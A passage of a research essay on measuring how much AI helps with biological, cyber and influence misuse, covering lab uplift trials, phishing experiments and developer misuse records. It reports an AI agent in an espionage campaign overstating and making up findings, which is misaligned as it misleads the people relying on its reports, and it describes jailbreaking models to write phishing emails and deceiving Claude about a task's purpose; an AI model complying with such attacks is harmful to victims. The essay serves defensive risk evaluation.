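Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model to look for an effect. They estimated that AI access multiplies success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome. The 1.42 estimate is also for a single task. For the core workflow, the same model gave 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35).

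They then divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each one. The AI group was ahead at 21 steps and behind only at the last step of molecular cloning. (Active Site counts 16 of 17 steps in its shorter account, with the same exception.) This is weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were independent, because the same people attempted all the tasks and nobody could reach a late step without passing the earlier ones, so a small early lead carries forward. When the team modelled how far each person got, the probability that AI helped ranged from 81% to 96%, depending on the task. The preregistered intermediate milestones gave slightly weaker evidence that AI helped, because the AI group was a little behind on the one for virus production.

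The strongest result for a single task was in cell culture. The AI group succeeded more often and about six days earlier on average, although the difference in success rates just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who met the attendance requirement, the difference was significant, with 80% of the AI group succeeding compared with 63% of the control group. That comparison is less reliable because it excludes people who dropped out after random assignment, and AI may have affected who stayed.

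"No significant effect" therefore refers to whether AI raised the number of people who finished, while "some progress" refers to how far people got. Only nine people finished in total, so one or two lucky participants could have changed the ratio a great deal, whereas every participant contributes information about how far people got. AI agents showed a similar pattern on The Last Ones, where the average number of steps rose long before any agent completed the range. Progress at early stages may also never lead to completion of a pathway. An attacker could reach the hardest stage sooner and still fail there, although someone with more than eight weeks might use the time saved to try again.

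The trial also offers a rare check on multiplying stage probabilities. The control group's success rates at the three core tasks multiply to about 1%, but 6.6% of the group completed all three. Part of the gap exists because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production. The rest suggests that the same people tended to do well across tasks. The percentages imply that 14 people in the control group completed cloning and nine produced the virus. If the two were unrelated, one or two people would be expected to complete both, but five did. A risk model that treated these stages as independent would have underestimated novices' chances of completing all three tasks severalfold.

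### What forecasters expected

In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, 77 forecasters predicted the outcome before they knew the results. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a median forecast of 12% without AI and 27% with it. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest, at 8% and 16%. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, but they expected a smaller proportional gain from AI than the superforecasters did.

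The institute also asked how likely a human-caused disease outbreak, accidental or deliberate, was to kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage in 2028. The median answer fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after the forecasters saw the trial's results. The forecasters also estimated the risk for imagined results of a later trial. Their median estimate was 0.3% if only 5% of its AI group succeeded, and 0.7% if 25% did, compared with 5% of the control group. A fivefold gain in laboratory success roughly doubled their estimate of the risk, which makes sense if they saw laboratory skill as one of several things an outbreak depends on. These figures are judgements, but estimates of biological risk have little else to draw on for the later stages.

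### Biology tasks on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, seems to support the opposite conclusion. The researchers gave 57 novices questions and coding problems from eight biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87).

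The 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of success, p / (1 − p), rather than the success rates. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so the ratio of the rates (the risk ratio) is nearer 3.4. The two measures can differ widely, as in Active Site's cell-culture task, where the risk ratio was 1.25 and the odds ratio about 1.8. Even measured by the risk ratio, the gain on the computer-based tasks is much larger than any found in the laboratory trial.

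Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned only the 47 participants with scientific or technical backgrounds, who did the long coding tasks. The other ten, who had backgrounds such as English and philosophy, answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without AI. Alternation removes the effect of differences in ability because each person is compared with themselves, but much of the evidence comes from these ten people.

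AI raised scores on seven of the eight tests. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory troubleshooting, novices averaged 5% without AI and 28% with it, while experts without AI averaged 22%. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so they might have scored higher with more time.

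The exception was a long virology task, on which the control group scored 58% and the AI group 53%. Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the key scientific paper, which they suspect removed most of the advantage of having a model. If so, a control group's resources can determine whether a study finds uplift. The task also had other problems, since the team accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

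Models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. On one test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49% and assisted novices 25%. On LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions, the scores were 61% and 42%. Novices beat the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, but this result is doubtful because some participants had found questions from that test online.

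An uplift study measures the combined effect of what a model can do and how well people use it. If people get only half the benefit the model could give them, their skill with AI is a bottleneck, which practice or better software could ease without any change to the model. That skill also matters less when an agent does the work alone, so for computer-based stages, a trial with novices may give a lower estimate than a test of the model by itself.

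Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This figure comes largely from an automated reading of what participants wrote, so it isn't a refusal rate. A participant who never triggered a refusal would count the same as one who got around several.

### Wrong advice as a bottleneck

Both studies used models from the same period, so the age of the models can't explain why the studies' results differ. They may differ because laboratory work depends on manual skill that a chatbot can't supply, or because the models gave worse advice on the actual laboratory tasks than expected from their test scores.

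*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, helps to separate the two. The team read the AI group's laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, concentrating on molecular cloning, the one task where the AI group had done worse. Before starting bench work, participants had to choose the right components from a list and a suitable method for combining them, all of which they could do on a computer.

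Many participants requested several components, including the right ones, and the original coding counted this as correct. By that coding, almost everyone who got as far as requesting materials had chosen correctly. The notebooks showed which components they had used in their last attempt. Of the 60 people who requested materials, 27 had used the wrong components, and another four had used the wrong method.

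| AI group, molecular cloning | Original records | Recount from notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Appeared able to succeed at the bench | 56 | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate at the bench | 21% | 41% |

The same number of people completed the task in both columns, but the columns differ on where most people failed. In the original records, 93% of people passed the choosing stage and only 21% of those succeeded at the bench, so manual skill looked like the obstacle. In the recount, 48% passed the choosing stage and 41% of those succeeded at the bench.

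The two diagnoses lead to different predictions about better models. If a new model gave all 60 people perfect advice about components and methods, about 13 would complete the task at a bench success rate of 21%, barely more than the original 12. At 41%, about 25 would. The figure of 25 is an upper estimate, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans likewise put the bench success rate at up to 41%.

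They also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes in the transcripts, and that the mid-2025 models handled poorly written questions much less well. They expect trials with newer models to find more uplift. This inference is reasonable for the choosing stage, but it comes from comparing advice, not from watching new participants follow it. Correcting the plan would not have helped the 17 of 29 people who had a workable plan but still failed at the bench.

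The recount describes where people in the AI group failed, but it can't show by itself whether they would have done better without a model. Hong and colleagues' data suggest that the models' advice on this task was about as useful as the internet. The AI group started requesting materials sooner, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

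Tacit knowledge is know-how that people find hard to write down or teach, such as recognising by eye whether cells are healthy. Sceptics of AI-enabled biological attacks often argue that a novice can't get it from a chatbot. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also written for SecureBio, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) reply that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in weeks without supervision, but needs years of experience to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. They argue that the simplest path to misuse requires only basic skills, so inexperience is a weaker barrier than it seems.

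They argue that these skills are easy to learn, citing the 131,500 biology degrees they count for the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an annual genetic engineering competition. Most of these people had teachers, though, so the numbers are weak evidence that someone working alone could learn the skills.

Active Site's control group is a better test, because its members had neither a teacher nor AI. More than half succeeded at cell culture, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. This supports Jia and colleagues on basic skills. Success rates on the other core tasks were much lower, at 18% and 12%. These rates could be evidence of a barrier, but after the cloning recount we can no longer assume that it was manual.

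Participants' opinions are also ambiguous. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the AI group's belief that the models were helping fell between weeks two and eight. This fits the view that people learn physical skills better from demonstrations than from text. It also means that novices could already pick up some tacit knowledge from free videos.

Repeating the notebook analysis for virus production would narrow the disagreement. If most failures there also began with a wrong plan, better models could remove much of the barrier. If most people had a sound plan and still failed, the sceptics would have a stronger case.

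### From a compliant model to a click

Fraud experiments can link a model's response more directly to what happens to people, because the intended victims can take part. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, first tested whether six models would write phishing emails, which try to trick the reader into clicking a link or giving up information. They sent each model 40 requests. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 were the least likely to comply. Each of the other four complied with at least 70% of the requests in one or more categories.

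They then sent AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers from two organisations in California. The volunteers had agreed to take part in a study about emails, and each received one to three. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked a link, a rate of 4.5% across the 268 emails sent. The link led to a page that explained the study.

The number of clicks did not closely track the models' willingness to help. The 91 emails written by Meta's models drew eight of the 12 clicks, Grok's 83 drew three, and Claude's 22 drew one. DeepSeek's 40 and GPT's 33 drew none, although DeepSeek was among the more compliant models. These numbers are too small to rank the models. If every email had the same 4.5% chance of drawing a click, a batch of 40 would still draw none about 16% of the time. But they do show that a model's compliance rate can't replace a measurement of how often people fall for its emails.

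A click is also an early stage of fraud. Heiding and Lermen describe the volunteers who clicked as "compromised", but nobody in the study entered a password or sent money. One of those who clicked, a retired doctor aged 85, said in an interview that he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

The volunteers may have been unusually careful, since they knew they were in a study about emails and received several within a few days. But the study didn't compare the AI's emails with emails written by people, so it can't show whether AI made the fraud more effective.

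An earlier experiment did include comparison groups. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) reports that 54% of recipients clicked a link in emails that an AI system had produced by itself. The rate was the same for emails by human experts and 12% for control emails. The uplift therefore depends on the attacker's skill. Someone whose own emails would do no better than the control emails gets 4.5 times as many clicks by using the AI system, while an expert gets no more.

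The expert may still save time on each email and so send more of them. In terms of expected harm, AI then raises the number of attempts but not the chance that each one succeeds. A trial that measures only the success rate would find no uplift for experts, even if each could now reach many more people.

### Sample size, participants and ageing models

The laboratory trial would have needed many more people to answer its main question precisely. By the standard formula, a trial with a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% needs about 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as Active Site had. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter threshold for new causal claims, P < 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05, which would raise the requirement to about 600 people in each group. None of the significant cell-culture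 results would meet that threshold. Researchers need fewer people if they measure intermediate stages, where success rates are closer to 50%, but results from those stages are less direct evidence about whether people can complete the pathway.

A researcher who co-authored the Active Site study argues in a piece for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, that money is not the main obstacle to larger trials. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with the piece's estimates of $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks. It also took a team of four more than a year, and few people can run such a trial. Most of the costs are fixed, so testing a second model in the same trial adds relatively little. However, a benchmark can be rerun on every new model without recruiting anyone.

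The participants in these studies differ from attackers in ways that could bias the results in either direction. Active Site paid its volunteers by the hour, with a bonus at the end, and did not allow them to study the tasks at home. A determined attacker could study every evening for a year. But many attackers would lack the scientific education that most of the volunteers had, and they would have to obtain the materials and set up a laboratory, which Active Site did for its participants. The trial also treated the tasks separately, so nobody had to carry their own results through from start to finish, and the measured pathway was shorter than the real one, as with AISI's ranges.

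Participants' skill with AI varied as well. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although models could have used photographs to help diagnose problems. Those who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, but people may have used it most when they were struggling, so this doesn't prove that AI was useless.

Novices are also only one kind of attacker. AI might help trained scientists more, because they can recognise bad advice and ask better questions. METR's author considers trials with teams of experts essential but much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure, and the work needs closer oversight because the results could be dangerous.

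Models also change faster than researchers can run trials. Four leading models came out during the Active Site trial, and Hong and colleagues published their results six months after it ended. The guidelines advise researchers to keep the model version fixed so that everyone in the AI group receives the same treatment. Hong and colleagues instead added GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before it. This made the trial more realistic but made it less clear what it had tested. The METR author proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run on each new model.

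Forecasters expected little change from newer models. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked them to imagine repeating the trial, their median prediction for the AI group was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The cloning recount is a reason to expect a larger change, because about half of the people who requested materials for that task used the wrong components or the wrong method, and some of those failures may have come from mistakes that newer models no longer make.

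Keeping AI away from the control group is also becoming harder. Active Site had to block AI summaries in search engines, and four of its 76 control participants still reported occasional AI use, though excluding them did not change the conclusions. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids this problem by giving everyone AI. The pilot randomly assigned participants to an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, or a newer one, Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of working time to make a program for training AI models run faster. Participants with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Although the task was unrelated to misuse, a developer could use a similar trial to measure how much a new release adds to what attackers can already use. The trial would not measure how much the older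 model already helps them.

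## Records of real misuse, sorted by stage

Experiments with volunteers show how much AI helps with tasks researchers have chosen, but not which tasks attackers use it for. Model developers and security companies have some evidence of attackers' use in their logs and incident files. Sorting this evidence by stage shows which stages of a harm pathway attackers already use AI for, and which take them the most effort.

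Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind built an evaluation framework on such records in March 2025. It has four steps: collect typical attacks, find their costly stages, test a model on those stages, and estimate how much cheaper the model would make an attack.

### Seven typical attacks

For the first step, the team analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Their sources include a Google study of how known hacking groups from more than 20 countries used its Gemini model. The examples cover the whole kill chain, from reading up on a target's staff to finding sensitive documents in large stores of data. Some are little more than research questions, so 12,000 is not the number of attacks.

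The team combined these records with incident files from Mandiant, Google's security subsidiary, and a public database of major incidents. They settled on seven typical attacks:

- phishing
- malware, such as ransomware
- denial of service, which floods a service until it fails
- interception of other people's communications
- SQL injection, which reaches a website's database through its input fields
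- zero-day attacks, which use flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in a website that visitors trust

The list covers attacks chosen because they were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. Because of that last criterion, the list can't show what share of all cyberattacks AI could affect. SQL injection and cross-site scripting are ways into a system, and an attacker would need to complete further stages to cause damage.

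### What each stage costs an attacker

Finding a zero-day flaw can take experts months, which has kept some attacks out of reach for all but well-funded groups. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main cyber risk from advanced AI is that it could sharply reduce the expert time and money attacks require. If a demanding stage of an existing kind of attack took far less of either, more people could attempt it, and expected harm would rise even if each attempt were no more likely to succeed.

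The team used Mandiant's files and a survey to find which stages of an attack are expensive. In the survey, ten offensive security experts at Google considered 13 major attacks from 2010 to 2023, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. They estimated the days of labour and other expenses each stage would require if a Google security specialist of median skill repeated the attack without AI. The team converted the labour into money using a salary of $500,000, and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

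| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% |
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.9% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% |

These figures are rough. For six of the attacks, only one expert made an estimate and a second commented on it. SolarWinds alone raised the average cost of the last stage from $16,500 to $525,000. The costs are also those of a skilled attacker. A beginner may be unable to do work that takes a Google specialist two days, and so could gain far more from AI at that stage than its share of the cost suggests.

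### A score proposed but not reported

The fourth step would combine the test results into a "cost differential score" for each model. The score would reflect how often the AI succeeds, how long it takes compared with a person or older tools, how much skill the user still needs, and how easily the AI can repeat the work on new targets. Rodriguez and colleagues compare this to measuring inflation, where statisticians reprice the same basket of goods every year. They report success rates and a colour-coded chart of potential savings by stage, but no score for any model.

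A simple version is easy to write down. If stage i accounts for a share wᵢ of an attack's cost, and AI removes a fraction sᵢ of the cost of that stage, the whole attack becomes cheaper by:

saving = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₇s₇

At the survey's average cost shares, an AI that did all the exploitation work for free would reduce the total cost by just under 10%, while one that halved the cost of weaponization would reduce it by 18%.

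### What Gemini 2.0 Flash could do

To test the bottlenecks, the team gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 unpublished hacking challenges from the firm Pattern Labs and allowed it up to 30 commands for each. According to the later version of the paper, the model solved 11: both trivial challenges, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones.

| Skill | Success rate | Implied count |
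|---|---|---|
| Operational security (avoiding detection and identification) | 40% | 6 of 15 |
| Malware development | 30% | 3 of 10 |
| Reconnaissance | 11.11% | 1 of 9 |
| Vulnerability exploitation | 6.25% | 1 of 16 |

The paper gives the percentages. The counts are the only ones that match those percentages and add up to 11 successes in 50 challenges, assuming each challenge belongs to one group.

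Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that evaluators had concentrated on exploitation, where this model did worst, and were neglecting reconnaissance, avoiding detection and keeping access to a system, where AI showed more potential. Their results support the claim of greater potential in avoiding detection but hardly in reconnaissance, where the model solved one challenge. The groups of challenges are also so small that one more success at exploitation would have doubled the success rate there to 12.5%. The team suggests that the model may have done better at operational security because those challenges depended less on long sequences of error-free commands.

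A high success rate doesn't guarantee a large saving either. Suppose the AI tries each stage first at negligible cost, and the specialist does the work only if the AI fails, so that sᵢ is the AI's success rate. If malware development represents all of weaponization, a 30% success rate makes the average attack about 11% cheaper. If operational security represents installation and command and control, where the team considers it most relevant, a 40% success rate saves only about 4%.

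Rodriguez and colleagues judged that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities, and that AI at the time mainly added speed and scale. Those results are now out of date. In Irregular's 2026 tests, GPT-6 Astra did far better at exploitation than at avoiding detection. This reverses the order of difficulty that Rodriguez and colleagues found, although the two sets of challenges differ.

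### A year of banned accounts

A larger and more recent record, from Anthropic, covers 832 accounts the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) sorts the accounts' activity by ATT&CK tactic.

Most of these users wanted help with preparation and concealment. The model helped 69% of them develop tools such as malware, and 84.4% used it in some way to get past defences. Only 54 of them (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one machine to another inside a victim's network. These figures fit Rodriguez and colleagues' view that evaluators should test evasion. They also match the survey of costs, since attackers most often turned to AI for weaponization, the most expensive stage.

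Guru and colleagues gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up the threat the user posed, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential damage. A pathway estimate instead multiplies its factors, so a missing stage reduces it to zero. The team preferred addition because someone who has built working malware but has no known victim still deserves attention. Addition makes sense for deciding whom to investigate, but they acknowledge it means the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

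Users who moved laterally with the model's help had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all users. Part of that gap may arise because the score counts how much the model contributed. The number of different techniques a user employed predicted risk poorly. The median user employed 16. The user with the highest possible score employed 30, which dozens of medium-risk users matched or exceeded, but had written software that let the AI carry out one stage after another.

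### An espionage campaign, stage by stage

That user was a Chinese state-sponsored group whose campaign Anthropic detected in September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

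| Stage | What the AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the organisations and deceived the model about the purpose of the work |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the targets' systems, several at once | Gave general direction |
| Breaking in | Found flaws and prepared the attacks | Approved each move to a live attack |
| Spreading through the network | Collected and tried out login credentials | Approved the use of credentials and access to sensitive systems |
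| Taking data | Searched, sorted and extracted it | Approved what to take |
| Handover | Wrote the records | Apparently passed access to other teams |

In one example, the AI spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. The AI's 80 to 90% share of the work does not measure its uplift, because people made the decisions on which every later stage depended, and the tools were mostly standard ones that a skilled team could have run without AI, though more slowly.

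The model also overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting credentials that didn't work, so its operators had to check its results. A test that relied on the agent's own progress reports would have counted the affected stages as complete.

Refusals did not stop this campaign, because each task looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic eventually detected it from the sustained pattern of activity, then banned accounts over ten days and notified victims. By then, the group had broken into a handful of its targets.

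### Operations in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Four of the cyber cases show how the work was divided.

| Operation | Stages with substantial AI work | What people did | How far it got before disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage | Reconnaissance, phishing, keeping access, sorting stolen data | Directed the intrusions and adjusted the AI's standing instructions | Stole email from at least eight organisations |
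| Extortion by suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters group | Finding credentials, exploring networks, bulk theft | Set goals and demanded payment | Stole more than a terabyte from one company |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Reconnaissance, searching for new flaws, work inside networks | Stepped in to run the actual intrusions | Reached systems or records at three organisations |
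| One French-speaking political activist | Reconnaissance, writing attack tools, checking findings | Pursued political targets and published stolen data | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets |

In all four cases, some victims had already lost data or control of their systems when Anthropic intervened. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, which would not include an operation that ended at the first refusal, so these four are not evidence that developers always act late.

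The activist's record is unusual because it gives the number of targets as well as the number of break-ins. One person got into a third of the targeted organisations. Estimating uplift from that rate would require a comparable campaign by someone working without AI, but the rate is closer to a pathway measure than a count of harmful prompts is.

People generally still chose the targets, reviewed the results and made money from them. Anthropic also warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, because a person directed every step in several of its most serious cases. Another group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, largely to get access to an unreleased Claude model, but never got it.

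Google's reports describe increasing automation over the year. In February, Google wrote that attackers were "beginning to show interest" in building agents. In September, ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* described a case from Google's research in which agents broke into a cloud system, then planned, built and ran a mass theft of credentials, all in under six hours. Google disrupted several campaigns of this kind by disabling accounts and other assets, according to SecurityBrief US.

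By November, Google had attributed the first fully automated AI cyberattack to Russian-speaking hackers. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that such tools give up stealth for speed and leave conspicuous traces. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, explains that the system wrote and launched its attacks without human input but used flaws that already had patches. Installing those patches would have protected a victim from these attacks, however well the agent performed at every other stage.

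*GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May by Google Threat Intelligence Group, describes an earlier case, the first zero-day exploit (an attack on an unpatched flaw) that the group believes criminals developed with AI. They planned to use it against many victims, but Google may have prevented this by finding the flaw first and alerting the software's maker. The exploit bypassed a second login check. AI had apparently made the hard stage of developing the exploit easier, but attackers still needed a valid password to use it.

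### Influence operations without an audience

A covert influence operation is an attempt to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it. Writing the material is an early stage, and AI makes it easy. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. Most of the articles Anthropic found drew little visible response, and Anthropic removed the agency's account before the network had built a real audience.

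A much smaller operation in the Central African Republic reached more people. A Russian-speaking operator chose the topics and talking points, Claude turned them into scripts and articles, and a local radio station broadcast the results every day. On a six-category scale of how widely such content spreads, Anthropic put this operation in the fourth category and the French network in the second. Reach depended on access to an audience, which the operator already had through the radio station, rather than on the number of articles.

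Claude refused one of that operator's requests, which was to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. The operator attributed the material to anonymous sources instead. This would count as a success for the safeguard in a refusal test. The refusal may have protected those people, but the operation continued until Anthropic removed the account after a tip from outside investigators.

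AI may also be only a small part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an investigation of AI-written social media posts uncovered a much broader operation, which included a website of copied academic work and had a relatively small audience. In a later Russian case, local employees in Latin America did original research for a fake institute, apparently without knowing who ran it, while the operators used ChatGPT to forge documents that they presented as leaks. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the operation mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. OpenAI banned the accounts, which cut off the operators' access to ChatGPT but could not remove the institute or its staff.

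### Misuse that the records miss

A developer sees only what happens on its own platform. Google doesn't believe that the criminals with the zero-day exploit used Gemini. It inferred that they had used AI from the style of the code, which included an invented severity rating. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no log with any developer. Even on a monitored platform, several of the groups in Anthropic's report used stolen access keys, so their activity appeared under the names of legitimate customers. Anthropic also can't directly see what happens to an influence operation's material after it leaves Claude, so it relies on outside research to find out whether anybody read it.

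The records also over-represent the misuse that is easiest to catch. Suppose 1,000 attackers each ask a model a few questions, and another 100 run whole operations through it. If the developer catches 2% of the brief users and 50% of the heavy ones, its records will contain 20 brief users and 50 heavy ones. Heavy users would make up 71% of the records but only 9% of the attackers. Guru and colleagues narrowed Anthropic's records further, to 832 accounts with enough detail to sort by tactic.

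Changes over time are hard to interpret for the same reason. The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of their year to 56% in the second. They point to a shift towards work inside victims' networks, but accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. Likewise, Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, but this could be because safeguards were strong, attackers had no access to those models, or nobody noticed the misuse.

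How often attackers use AI at a stage doesn't measure uplift. Attackers might ask for help with malware because they couldn't write it themselves, or because asking saves them an hour. They might rarely ask for help with lateral movement because the model is bad at it, because it refuses, or because they don't need it. If every attacker now uses AI in some way, as Google's chief threat analyst John Hultquist told ITPro, investigators can't tell from its presence in an incident whether the attack would have failed without it. They would have to compare similar attackers with and without the model, and logs rarely allow that.

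Experts' cost estimates avoid some of these biases, but they describe attacks that people carried out without AI. When the cost of one stage falls, the other stages make up a larger share of the total. If weaponization cost nothing and the other costs stayed the same, exploitation's average share would rise from 9.8% to about 15%, and delivery's from 8.3% to about 13%. Both would then pass the 10% threshold for a bottleneck, even though neither had become harder.

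## How the choice of metric affects where safeguards go

A company that publishes a safety metric has a reason to choose safeguards that improve it. Refusal training lowers an attack success rate (ASR), and so do filters on prompts and responses if testers leave them switched on. Faster account bans might stop more attackers, but they wouldn't change an ASR measured on separate prompts, because the testers never use an account long enough to be banned.

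| Metric | Safeguards that improve it | Safeguards that leave it unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate or ASR | Refusal training, input and output filters | Account checks, supplier screening, patching |
| Capability score | Removing knowledge from the training data | Refusals and filters, if testers switch them off |
| Pathway estimate | All of the above, plus detection and response in the victim's network | Measures at stages missing from the map |

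A high capability score can also persuade a developer to restrict a model's release, although the restriction doesn't change the score.

In a hypothetical example, 100 attackers a year use a hosted model, and 40 of them get all the help they need. Better refusal training would cut that number to 30. With better monitoring, the same 40 would still get their first answers, but the developer would catch all but 10 before they finished. A developer judged on attack success rate would pay for the training, while one judged on completed pathways would pay for the monitoring.

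The table follows from how testers calculate each metric. It doesn't prove that developers choose safeguards this way, and they don't always. For example, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity in a year, which didn't improve its models' refusal rates.

### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published a capability score alongside the safeguard it had chosen. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company's new model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws during the later rounds of training. Moonshot traced this to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and learns from the results. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

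The company then compared the released model with a version trained on the full data. In its test, an agent gets three attempts to exploit each of a set of recently disclosed flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also includes scores for the previous model and a rival open-weight model.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
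| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with the hacking material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |

*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) quotes Moonshot's aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Removing data made a difference by that standard, since the full-data version would have beaten DeepSeek's model and the released one does not. But the removal took away only about a sixth of the improvement, and the released model still solves more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3. A defender facing the model will care more about the 81% than about its rank.

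The gap would probably narrow if an attacker made more than three attempts at each task, but it might not close, because the released model may be unable to do some tasks no matter how many attempts are made.

Moonshot's test also covers only one stage of an attack. If the removal changed nothing else and the stages were independent, it would make the model about 10% less likely to complete a pathway that needed one such exploit. But the model might also do worse at other stages, or it might find a route that needs no new exploit. Running both versions of the model on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, would be a better check.

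The metric may not be the main reason Moonshot chose this safeguard. Baptista points out that the developer of an open-weight model has less ability to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards once the files have spread. Moonshot's weights became public on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). A company that has already decided on an open release can't rely on account bans, whatever a pathway estimate shows.

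Removing knowledge only helps if attackers can't easily restore it. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tests this on models trained on protein data. The researchers left viral proteins out of the initial training data for models of several sizes. The models became worse at tasks involving viral proteins but not at others, and the larger models lost more. The researchers then measured how hard it was to recover the lost ability by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) concludes that filtering was effective and selective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

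Earlier studies of language models were more encouraging, finding that undoing this kind of filtering took orders of magnitude more computing than undoing safeguards added after the initial training. That may not hold for Kimi K3.1 Pro, because Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a further-trained version of Kimi K3. Leaving material out of the later rounds of training would not erase what Kimi K3 had already learned. A capability score at release doesn't measure how long the safeguard will last, so testers would also need to report how much computing it takes to reverse it.

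### Can withheld code be a chokepoint?

Some developers of biological AI tools, which predict or design molecules, publish a paper about a tool but keep its code and trained model private. They may want to protect its commercial value, limit misuse, or both. Access to the tool is then a chokepoint for any pathway that needs it, unless people can get the same abilities elsewhere.

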